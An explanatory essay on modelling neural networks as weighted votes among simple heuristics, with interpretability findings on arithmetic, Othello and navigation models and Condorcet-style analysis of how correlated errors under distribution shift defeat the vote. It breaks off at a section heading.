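# When aggregated heuristics fail together under distribution shift

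## What does it mean to treat a network as a vote among heuristics?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs match a collection of examples. An image classifier, for instance, learns from labelled photographs to give a new photograph a score for every possible label. No programmer writes the rules for assigning these scores, but they can be described as a weighted vote among many heuristics. Each heuristic is a simple rule that responds to one pattern in the input and pushes the output toward some answers, and the answer with the largest total wins.

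If a network works like a vote among many mediocre heuristics, it can be very accurate as long as the heuristics err on different inputs. If the data change so that many of them err on the same inputs, the network can fail even though nothing inside it has changed.

### A classifier for cows

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy example in which a classifier has to tell cows, camels and dogs apart. In the training photographs, cows have spotted coats and stand on grass, camels have brown coats and stand on sand, and dogs have black coats and stand on a floor. A network could learn to recognise each animal by its shape, its coat or the background, or it could learn all three rules.

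Give the shape rule a weight of 0.8, the coat rule 0.7 and the background rule 0.6, and let each rule put its whole weight behind one animal. Four photographs of cows then produce these totals:

| Photograph | Cow | Camel | Dog | Lead of "cow" over its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted cow on grass | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Spotted cow on sand | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Brown cow on a floor | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
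| Brown cow on sand | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 |

The classifier still labels the spotted cow on sand correctly, because only one rule gets it wrong. Two rules get each brown cow wrong. For the brown cow on the floor, the coat rule votes for camel and the background rule votes for dog, so the wrong votes are split and cow narrowly wins. For the brown cow on sand, both rules vote for camel, and the classifier gets the photograph wrong.

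### The vote as a sum

Write x for the input and c for a candidate answer. Let h_{i,c}(x) be the strength with which heuristic i supports answer c on input x, with a negative value if it counts against c. The weight w_i says how much the heuristic matters, and it stays fixed once training ends. The product of the two is the heuristic's vote, and the score of an answer is the sum of its votes:

s_c(x) = Σ_i w_i h_{i,c}(x)

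Machine-learning researchers usually call this score a logit. If y is the right answer, the margin is its score minus the score of its strongest rival:

m(x) = s_y(x) − max_{c≠y} s_c(x)

The output is wrong when the margin is negative. The last column of the table lists margins.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) defines a heuristic for one narrow task, deciding which of two measured quantities is larger. A heuristic there is a comparison rule that is based on a simple cue and disagrees with the correct rule on at least one input. For example, given 110 cm and 1.2 m, a rule that compares only the numerals picks 110 cm, and a rule that compares only the units picks 1.2 m. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the numerals favour 110 cm by about 1.96 and the units favour 1.2 m by 2, so the sum correctly favours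 1.2 m, but by only about 0.04. With equal weights and exact votes, the sum of the two rules is right on every input. If each rule gives only a direction, however, the votes on this pair tie at one each, so the result depends on how finely the votes are graded.

Sasaki and colleagues also warn that a weighted sum can predict a model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them, and that the same model may use both heuristics and exact computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tie the idea more closely to the model's internals. Their "bag of heuristics" consists of single neurons that each slightly raise the scores of some answers.

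The sum is more than a metaphor in the last step of a transformer, the architecture that most current language models use. According to teaching material from the Bau Lab, a transformer's final scores come from a linear map applied to a running total of its components' outputs. Leaving aside a normalisation step, each component therefore adds its own contribution to each score. But components also take earlier components' outputs as input and transform them nonlinearly, so the combined effect of two changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects. As a commenter on *The residual expansion*, a post about transformers, points out, the output is therefore not a sum over separate paths from input to output. The additive model describes the last step well, but it leaves open whether the terms in the sum are simple, recognisable rules.

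### Why many weak votes can be accurate

The simplest case has two possible answers and n heuristics of equal weight. Each heuristic adds 1 to the margin when it is right and subtracts 1 when it is wrong. Its competence p is the probability that it is right on some stated set of inputs. Each heuristic therefore adds 2p − 1 to the margin on average, and n heuristics together add n(2p − 1). This total is the signal, which grows in proportion to n.

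The noise is the typical distance of the margin from its average. If the heuristics' errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the margin is 2√(np(1 − p)). It grows only with the square root of n, because some of the errors cancel. The ratio of signal to noise therefore also grows with the square root of n.

The majority's accuracy rises quickly as heuristics are added, even if no individual heuristic improves. A single heuristic with a competence of 0.55 is barely better than a coin flip. With 101 of them, the expected margin is about 10 votes and the standard deviation is also about 10, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001, the expected margin is about 100 and the standard deviation is about 31, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

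### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The difference between two scores then equals the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. In an example from the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* in Dive into Deep Learning, a lead of 1.2 makes one label e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable as another. A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it selects. If there are only two possible answers, a lead of 1.2 gives a confidence of about 77%.

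Vaintrob, in *Logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits*, uses forecasters to explain why it makes sense to add scores of this kind. Suppose ten forecasters each put the odds of an event at 2 to 1. If the event was an even bet to begin with, and the forecasters' information is independent once the outcome is fixed, their odds should be multiplied, which is the same as adding the logarithms of the odds. The combined odds are then 1,024 to 1. This argument depends mostly on the independence. If all ten forecasters base their odds on the same news story, the evidence supports only 2 to 1, but adding the logarithms still gives 1,024 to 1.

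A forecaster or a network is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. This differs from accuracy. A classifier that is right 55% of the time and always reports 55% confidence is perfectly calibrated but of little use. Like competence, calibration can hold on one set of inputs and fail on another.

### What a change in the data does to the vote

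A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The difference may be in the background of a photograph or the wording of a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists prompts far from the training distribution as one source of language-model errors.

An invariant feature predicts the label both in training and after a distribution shift, as the animal's shape does in the example. A spurious feature predicts it in training but may stop doing so after the shift, as grass does when a cow walks onto a beach. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data as a test set, so if every cow in the data stands on grass, a rule for grass and a rule for cow shapes get the same test score. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue more generally in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that test data from the same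 distribution cannot distinguish between rules that all fit it, and that only systematically different data can.

A shift can make a vote less accurate by making individual heuristics less competent. If competence falls from 0.55 to 0.51 and the errors stay independent, a majority vote of 1,001 heuristics is right about 74% of the time instead of 99.9%. That is still better than the 51% of a single heuristic, and adding more voters would improve it further.

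A distribution shift can also make the errors more correlated without changing any heuristic's competence. The expected margin of the 1,001 heuristics stays at about 100, but the margin varies more around that average because the errors cancel less. In the extreme case, all 1,001 are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 55% of the time, as often as any single heuristic.

The most damaging change is when many heuristics come to favour the same wrong answer. With two possible answers, this pushes their competence below one half, and the arithmetic that made the vote accurate now makes it inaccurate. If 1,001 independent heuristics each have a competence of 0.45, the majority is right on fewer than one in a thousand inputs. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, state that when voters are each right with the same probability below one half, the chance of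 a correct majority falls toward zero as the group grows. Dietterich, in *Ensemble methods in machine learning*, notes the same effect for classifiers with uncorrelated errors.

This failure can happen even when the heuristics' errors are uncorrelated within the shifted data, because correlation depends on which inputs one counts. Suppose 90% of inputs are ordinary and each heuristic is right on them with probability 0.6, while the other 10% are shifted and each heuristic is right on them with probability 0.2. Suppose also that errors are independent within each group. The correlation between two heuristics' errors is then zero within either group but about 0.06 over all inputs, because an error by one heuristic makes it slightly more likely that the input is shifted. A large enough vote would still be right on almost every ordinary input and wrong on almost every shifted one. The Stanford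 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a similar case in which jurors reason separately but are all more likely to be wrong than right, because the witnesses seem honest but are lying.

With more than two possible answers, the vote can still be right when competence is below one half. Suppose the right answer is "dog", and 1,000 independent heuristics of equal weight each choose "dog" with probability 0.4 and "cow" and "camel" with probability 0.3 each. Then "dog" leads each rival by about 100 votes on average, several times the typical fluctuation. The right answer loses when enough of the wrong votes go to one rival, as they did for the brown cow on sand.

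### Heuristics in a network and networks in an ensemble

Whole networks can also be combined by voting. An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose outputs are averaged or put to a vote. *Ensemble learning* defines the combined classifier for two answers with the same formula as before, H(x) = w_1h_1(x) + … + w_Kh_K(x), where each h is now a complete classifier and the sign of H decides the answer.

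A toy example from Lin and colleagues shows how the two levels interact. One model uses shape and background, another uses shape and coat, and both receive a photograph of a brown dog on grass. The first gives 0.4 to dog, 0.6 to cow and 0 to camel. The second gives 0.4 to dog, 0 to cow and 0.6 to camel. Both are wrong, with a margin of −0.2. Their average gives 0.4 to dog and 0.3 to each of the others, which is right, with a margin of 0.1. Averaging the scores produces one sum over the heuristics in both models, in which the background and the coat each count for half as much. If the second model had also used the background instead of the coat, it would have repeated the first model's mistake, and the average would have been wrong too. If the ensemble had counted only each model's top-scoring label, cow and camel would have received one vote each and dog none.

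Evidence is easier to collect from ensembles than from a single network. Every member of an ensemble gives a complete answer, so a researcher can compute the correlation between members' errors directly. Inside a single network, the researcher must first decide what counts as a voter, and that choice is partly open. Merging the coat rule and the background rule into one heuristic would leave every score the same but change the number of voters and the correlations between them. Training also links the heuristics within a network because it adjusts all the weights together to reduce the same errors, so one heuristic's weight may depend on another's mistakes. Models trained separately have no such link, though they often share training data.

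The mathematics of correlated votes applies both to heuristics within a network and to networks within an ensemble, but a correlation measured at one level cannot stand in for a correlation at the other. Suppose ten separately trained classifiers all label the brown cow on sand a camel. Each may contain a coat rule and a background rule that failed together, but ten networks that relied only on the sand would produce the same labels. Similarly, if the ten networks made unrelated errors, the heuristics inside any one of them could still fail together. Telling these cases apart requires looking inside the networks.

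## Do real networks work like this?

Researchers usually study how a network works by changing one part of it and measuring how the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues did this for arithmetic in four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. All four date from 2024 or earlier, and none had extra training in arithmetic. The results fit the vote model fairly well. Studies of other tasks and later studies of arithmetic have found computations that a simple vote cannot describe.

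### Finding the neurons that do arithmetic

Each prompt was a bare problem such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B handles text in units called tokens, and every whole number below 1,000 is a single token, so the model has to produce the answer, 158, in one step. Each of its 32 layers has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes the information at each position. The MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the model's running total in proportion to that number.

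The researchers found the important components by activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and stored its activations. Then they ran it on another, such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's activation with the stored value. If the swap makes 158 less probable and 38 more probable, the component plays a part in the arithmetic. The components with the largest average effects form a "circuit". In Llama3-8B, three attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the MLPs in the second half of the model build up the answer.

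Nikankin and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing every activation outside it with its average value. They then measured the right answer's score as a fraction of the highest score, scaled so that 0 means every component has its average value and 1 means the model is intact. This measure, which they call faithfulness, was 0.96 for the circuit. It differs from accuracy because the model can give the right answer 96% of the highest score and still output a different answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness.

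The researchers then recorded how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and compared the responses with a list of candidate rules. A rule might be about the range a number falls in, its remainder when divided, or its digits. A neuron matched a rule if the rule fitted at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. By this test, 91% of the top neurons counted as heuristics. But the threshold is fairly lenient, and the researchers drew up the list after looking at the neurons. So most of the neurons have a recognisable tendency but do not follow their rules exactly.

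### How the votes add up to 158

Several neurons respond to "226 − 68 =". One responds when the second number leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 when divided by 50, as 68 does. It passes information to later layers and does not directly raise any answer's score. A neuron in layer 24 responds when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another responds when the result ends in 8, and raises the scores of numbers that end in 8.

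If the range neuron and the last-digit neuron each give equal support to every number that fits their rule, 158, 168 and 178 are tied. A neuron for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would break the tie, because only 158 fits. Only the sum of all three rules singles out the answer. The rules are not entirely separate, however, because neurons that respond to the result need information about both operands, and they get it from the same few attention heads.

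Two knockout experiments tested whether the heuristics cause the answers. In one, the researchers set all the neurons of one heuristic type to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. This is roughly what we would expect if the heuristics vote, since losing one heuristic would overturn only the answers with a small margin. Nikankin and colleagues add that some neurons do not respond to every prompt that fits their rule, so removing them has no effect on the prompts they don't respond to.

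In the other experiment, they removed the neurons whose rules fitted a particular prompt, whatever their type. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The heuristics built up gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

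### What happens when the answer is wrong

With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B's accuracy on these problems ranged from 84% for multiplication to 97% for addition. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The wrong answers had more associated heuristic neurons on average, so a lack of heuristics for those prompts does not seem to explain the errors. But those neurons' total contribution to the score of the right answer was slightly lower.

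The number of rules that apply to a prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will answer it correctly. This is consistent with the vote model, in which the outcome depends on the size of the votes. It does not establish that the heuristics failed together, because the researchers measured only the support for the right answer and not for its strongest rival. If the model answers 168 instead of the correct 158, the support for 158 may have been weak, or several heuristics may have added to the score of 168. Telling these apart requires measuring the votes for both numbers.

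### Later work on arithmetic

Follow-up studies from 2026 still mostly use Llama 3 models, so they provide better evidence about that family but little about the strongest current models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum, which supports the earlier findings.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B was right 75% of the time with symbols, 97% with code and 65% with word problems. Yet all three formats shared a compact set of important neurons. When a model solved a problem as code or as a word problem but failed it as symbols, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful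 run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none.

The successful run had already solved the same problem, so its activations contain the answer. The experiment locates the fault but does not explain it. The shared neurons can still produce the right answer, but they receive the wrong input from earlier in the network. A change of format can therefore make many heuristics fail at once even if each one is intact.

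*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found a more orderly arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked questions such as "what month is six months after August?", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. In one layer, 28 neurons do most of the addition. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP cut it only to 86%.

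These 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the period-2 group promotes even numbers, the period-10 group promotes numbers that end in 2, and the period-100 group promotes a broad range of numbers around 22. When the researchers removed the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it. The groups' outputs combine like votes, but all the groups compute the same sum, each at a different resolution.

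Researchers disagree about whether to call such a mechanism a bag of heuristics or an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes these as opposing views and gives the "Clock" account, in which a model adds numbers by something like rotation, as an example of an algorithm. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model trained on a compositional arithmetic task had neurons that almost perfectly matched a known periodic formula for modular addition, the kind used on a clock face.

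Whether the voters fail together depends less on the name than on the inputs they share. Suppose the model represented August as the seventh month. The period-2 group would favour odd numbers, the period-10 group numbers ending in 3, and the period-100 group numbers near 13. Each group would work correctly, but together they would strongly support the wrong sum.

### Othello

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of each other's pieces. It receives a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. It never receives a picture of the board, but a simple classifier can determine the state of each square from the model's activations with high accuracy.

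jylin04 and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that the model works out the board from many local rules. If a player moves at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, for instance, one rule pushes the model toward treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's pieces. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player whose turn it is. In such cases the model takes longer to reach the right board, but other rules in later layers eventually outweigh the mistake. This is close to the vote model's picture of mediocre rules whose errors cancel.

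The rules for choosing moves are much more accurate. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect, almost without error, board patterns that make a particular move legal. Removing such neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the move by 1.5 percentage points on average, but removing them from the last layer raised it by 15 points, so the last layer's neurons act as negative votes on legal moves. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities, since moves in the training games were picked at random from the legal ones. Negative votes fit the additive model, but neurons this accurate are not weak voters.

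The researchers could not rule out that the model also uses a compact algorithm. A commenter on the post points out that a fast circuit for exact addition also consists of many simple operations running in parallel, so it too would look like a mass of unrelated rules. Finding many simple rules inside a network therefore doesn't rule out an exact procedure that connects them. Another commenter notes that a transformer cannot feed the board it has computed at one move back into its early layers at the next, which makes a step-by-step algorithm difficult to build. A collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

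### Image classifiers

Some image classifiers are designed to work by voting. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, networks that score every small patch of an image separately and average the scores, ignoring where the patches are. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet's top five labels included the right one for 87.6% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. A vote among patches can therefore recognise most objects without representing how their parts fit together. A network that can combine distant parts of an image may still work differently.

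*Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu et al., 2023) looked for separate voters in ordinary vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or a truck, and the task was to name the vehicle. In training, 90% of the images with a 0 showed a car and 90% of those with a 1 showed a truck. In the shifted test, the digit was unrelated to the vehicle.

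The full model was right on about 57% of the shifted images. Keeping only the attention head that did best on a separate set of shifted images raised accuracy to about 64%. On Waterbirds, a bird classification task with misleading backgrounds, the same procedure raised accuracy from 83.4% to 85.7%. These gains are what one would expect if other heads were adding votes for the spurious feature. However, the heads did not separate the features completely, and many in the car-and-truck model picked up both the digit and the vehicle. Choosing the head also required labelled examples from after the shift, which developers often do not have.

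### A good map and wrong turns

A model with mostly good rules can also fail in a way that makes it look like a collection of bad ones. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. One, trained on random walks, made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its outputs was a tangle, and they concluded that the model was far from having learned the real map.

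In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same model, which they call TaxiGPT, and found an accurate map. The model has an internal feature for each of 4,516 intersections, and for 99.4% of them the feature alone identifies exactly which moves are legal. The last step resembles a vote between two mechanisms. The feature for the current intersection raises the scores of legal moves and lowers those of illegal ones, while a "goal compass" raises the scores of moves toward the destination and lowers those of moves away from it. When the researchers removed the compass, the model still made legal moves but often failed to reach distant destinations.

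The errors come from how the model stores its position. It uses superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. The test that produced the tangled map used trips with a median length of 32 moves, while training trips started 9 moves from their goal. Late in a long trip, when the goal is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and interference from other intersections grows.

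About a quarter of the illegal moves happened because the feature for a wrong intersection became the strongest. In another quarter, the feature for the right intersection was still the strongest, but the features for wrong intersections together added enough support to an illegal move for the model to make it. Removing this interference cut the probability of illegal moves in those cases by 90%. Most of the other errors came from more severe corruption of the position signal or from a feature that makes the model give up on the trip.

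Many errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar features. If the model confuses two such intersections, the wrong feature still makes legal moves more likely.

The vote model describes how TaxiGPT scores its moves, but the outputs alone can be misleading about why it fails. The rules that link intersections to moves are nearly perfect, but they fail together because they all depend on one estimate of where the taxi is.

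### Models that differ only outside their training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether examining a model's internals can predict its behavior after a shift. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In training, every string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. The test strings had equal numbers of each bracket but were not properly nested, like "())(".

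All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary data, but on the test strings some followed the nesting rule and others followed the counting rule. A small group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, even though that rule alone would have failed on half of the negative training examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training, and that these models suppress it on familiar data but not on the new strings.

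A fixed vote could produce the same outputs. Suppose the counting rule and the first-bracket rule each cast one vote for or against accepting a string, and a third vote is always against. The model then accepts a string only if both rules vote for it. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets begins with an opening bracket, so the counting rule alone determines the output. The test strings all have equal numbers, so the first bracket determines the output. We therefore cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the model switched on the first-bracket rule for the test strings or used it all along.

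The models' internals helped predict their behaviour. Some models had attention heads that tracked where in a string more brackets had closed than opened, and these models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. The researchers could identify these heads from ordinary data. A similar pattern predicted how 79 other models would form English questions.

But a head whose presence predicts that a model will follow a rule does not necessarily carry out that rule. Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of tracking head then followed the nesting rule less well, as expected. Models with the other type followed it better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule. The intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary data by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and shifted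 data were only weakly correlated (0.24). A knockout experiment on familiar inputs can therefore miss a component that strongly affects behavior after a shift. These were small models on artificial tasks, and the method relied on comparing hundreds of them, which nobody can do with a large commercial model.

### Telling a vote from other mechanisms

The vote model fits best where many components contribute to the scores in parallel, as in the late layers of the arithmetic models and in TaxiGPT's choice of moves. It fits less well where one computation depends on the result of another, as in the calendar questions. Llama-3.1-8B often fails on questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal state from such failures into an addition problem, the model gave the correct sum, such as 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added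 correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Counting votes for the final answer would not show which step had failed.

The model also does not easily account for gating, in which one signal controls whether another has any effect. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules. Some sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The transformers used much the same representation of the board for both games, and a circuit in the middle layers signalled which game was in play. Changing that signal could change which rules the transformers applied to the same moves. Gating also occurs within single neurons. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of its input. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 addition neurons took one reading from each of the two quantities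 being added.

Gating differs from an opposing vote. Suppose a grass heuristic adds 0.6 to the score for "cow", but the classifier should ignore grass in indoor photographs. An indoor heuristic could cancel that vote by subtracting 0.6, but it would also lower the score for indoor photographs of cows without grass. A gate would remove the grass vote indoors without affecting photographs that have no grass. Adding votes would still work if a single heuristic detected "grass and outdoors", but grass and location would then no longer have separate votes.

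Researchers could test for a simple vote by removing each rule alone and then both together. If removing one rule lowers the margin by 0.5 and removing the other lowers it by 0.3, then under a simple vote, removing both should lower it by 0.8. A very different result would suggest gating or a sequence of steps. The test should use the margin, because probabilities do not change in proportion to the scores, and it should include shifted inputs, given what Li and colleagues found. Researchers can detect a sequence of steps by restoring an intermediate result, such as a sum or a position, and checking whether the final answer recovers.

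Even a network that passes the test for a simple vote may not fail the way the vote model predicts. To find out, researchers would need to record each heuristic's votes for the right answer and for the strongest wrong answer, on the same inputs, before and after a shift.

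## How much does a vote gain when the voters' errors are correlated?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, as long as each voter is right more than half the time. Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, list the premises: there are two answers, equally likely beforehand, and only one is correct; all voters have the same competence and choose independently; and the group follows a simple majority. If 101 such voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

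Heuristics in a network all respond to the same input, so their errors are probably not independent. Voting then helps less, by an amount that depends on what makes them err together.

### Why more independent voters help

Suppose two voters join a group with an odd number of voters. They can change the result only if the old majority led by one vote and both of them vote against it. When the lead is one vote, the majority is right with probability p, as if a single voter had broken a tie. In that case, the new voters correct a wrong result with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)².

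At a competence of 0.6 these probabilities are 14.4% and 9.6%, so the larger group is more accurate. At 0.4 the two values are reversed, and each added pair of voters makes the majority less accurate.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a standard bound for n independent voters who are each right with probability p > ½. The probability that the majority is wrong is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). When p = 0.6, about 700 voters are enough to bring that probability below one in a million.

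### The effective number of votes

Write 1 when a voter is right and 0 when the voter is wrong. The variance of this record is p(1 − p), and if two voters have an error correlation of ρ, the covariance of their records is ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of right votes is the sum of the n individual variances and the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Zhu (2018), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, does this sum for classifiers with equal pairwise correlations. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right votes:

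Var(vote share) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With m independent voters the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This m is the effective number of votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, take the formula from a 1965 work by Kish. With an error correlation ρ of 0.1, 100 voters are worth about 9.2 independent ones, and 1,000 voters are worth about 9.9. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 at this correlation, 100 at a correlation of 0.01, and 2 at a correlation of 0.5.

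The formula compares variances, so 1,000 correlated voters can match ten independent ones in the formula without being exactly as accurate. Accuracy depends on how often the share of correct votes falls below one half, which can differ widely between two groups with the same competence and the same error correlation.

### How much correlation can a majority bear?

Boland and colleagues studied a group with an opinion leader in 1989. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has a competence of 0.6, meaning they are right with probability 0.6 when they judge independently. Each of the other voters copies the leader with probability f and otherwise votes independently. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right with probability 0.6(1 − f). This is above one half if f is below 1/6, so a large enough group will outvote a leader who is wrong. If f is above 1/6, a large group repeats the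 leader's mistakes and is right only 60% of the time. If everyone has competence p, where p is above one half, the threshold for f is 1 − 1/(2p).

The error correlation between two followers is f². At f = 0.1 the correlation is 0.01, and the majority vote of a very large group is almost always right. Raising f to 0.2 increases the correlation to only 0.04, but the majority is then no better than the leader alone.

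Ladha derived a more general guarantee for correlated voters in 1992. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a known variance can fall far below its average. A one-sided form of the inequality, applied to the vote share, shows that a majority is at least as accurate as a single voter if the effective number of votes is at least (p/(p − ½))². This threshold is 36 when the competence p is 0.6 and about 7 when it is 0.8.

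Since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, a large group with a competence of 0.6 has this guarantee only if its error correlation is below 1/36, or about 0.028. The opinion-leader group loses its advantage at exactly this correlation, which it reaches when f = 1/6. Groups with higher correlations may still gain from voting, but competence and correlation alone do not guarantee it.

### Easy and hard inputs

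As in the earlier example of ordinary and shifted inputs, voters can make the same mistakes because some inputs are harder than others. Let p(x) be the voters' competence on input x, and suppose that their votes are independent once the input is fixed. Condorcet's theorem and its reversal then apply to each input separately. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate therefore tends to the share of inputs on which p(x) is below one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half.

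The error correlation also has a simple form. Two voters are both right on input x with probability p(x)². Averaging this over all inputs and subtracting the square of the average competence p̄ leaves the variance of p(x), so

ρ = Var(p(x)) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

Fortuna and Bertalanič credit this result to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). The correlation here measures only how much competence varies from input to input.

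Suppose competence is 0.8 on easy inputs and 0.4 on hard ones, and a share h of the inputs is hard. The average voter is right with probability 0.8 − 0.4h, and the majority vote of a very large group is right with probability 1 − h.

| Share of hard inputs | Average voter | Very large majority | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 76% | 90% | 0.08 |
| One third | 67% | 67% | 0.16 |
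| 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.17 |
| 70% | 52% | 30% | 0.13 |

When the share of hard inputs, h, exceeds 1/3, the vote is less accurate than its average member, even though that member is right more than half the time until h reaches 3/4. If a distribution shift raises h from 10% to 50%, the average voter loses 16 percentage points of accuracy and the majority loses 40. The error correlation is a poor guide to this loss, because it falls as h rises from 50% to 70%, while the majority loses another 20 points.

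A medium-sized group can do better than a single voter or a very large group. When a third of the inputs are hard, a majority vote of nine is right about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for one voter or a very large group. Adding more voters barely helps on the easy inputs, where nine already get 98% right, but it keeps lowering the group's accuracy on the hard ones.

The easy and hard inputs can also be two classes. Zhu shows that a majority vote of weak classifiers can be less accurate than its average member if the classifiers lean toward one answer. Suppose each classifier answers "cow" for 70% of the photographs of cows and 60% of the other photographs. If half the photographs show cows, each classifier is right 55% of the time. A majority vote of many such classifiers answers "cow" nearly every time, so it is right only about 50% of the time.

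A majority vote among many voters can be reliable even when their errors are correlated. If each voter is right with probability 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.6 on the other half, the error correlation is 0.12. The effective number of votes then cannot exceed about 8, yet the majority of a large enough group is right on almost every input. Aksu proves that shared causes of error leave an error rate that adding voters cannot remove only when those causes can push the voters' accuracy below chance.

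Fortuna and Bertalanič also show that, with two possible answers, a very large vote can change accuracy by at most 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ). At an average competence of 0.8 and an error correlation of 0.9, this is about 3 percentage points in either direction. Repeated answers from one language model fit the assumptions well, because samples are independent once the question is fixed. In their experiments, plurality voting among such samples barely improved accuracy when the models answered directly.

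### A bound that holds for any correlation

When a majority vote is wrong, at least half of the voters are wrong. The vote's error rate is therefore at most twice the average voter's, however the errors are correlated. If the average voter is wrong on 5% of inputs, the vote is wrong on at most 10%. It comes close to that limit if 51 of 101 voters are wrong on the same tenth of the inputs and no voter is wrong on the rest.

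Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, treats this as the first-order bound for weighted majority votes. If the voters have unequal weights, the average error must use the same weights. The bound does not cover graded votes, such as those in a network, where one large wrong vote can outweigh many small right ones. It also guarantees nothing if a shift raises the average error above 50%.

A second-order bound limits the majority's error to four times the probability that two randomly chosen voters are both wrong. In the example with 10% hard inputs, the first-order bound is 48% and the second-order bound is 29%. With very many voters, the majority's actual error is 10%, so both bounds are loose.

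### The Gaussian error floor

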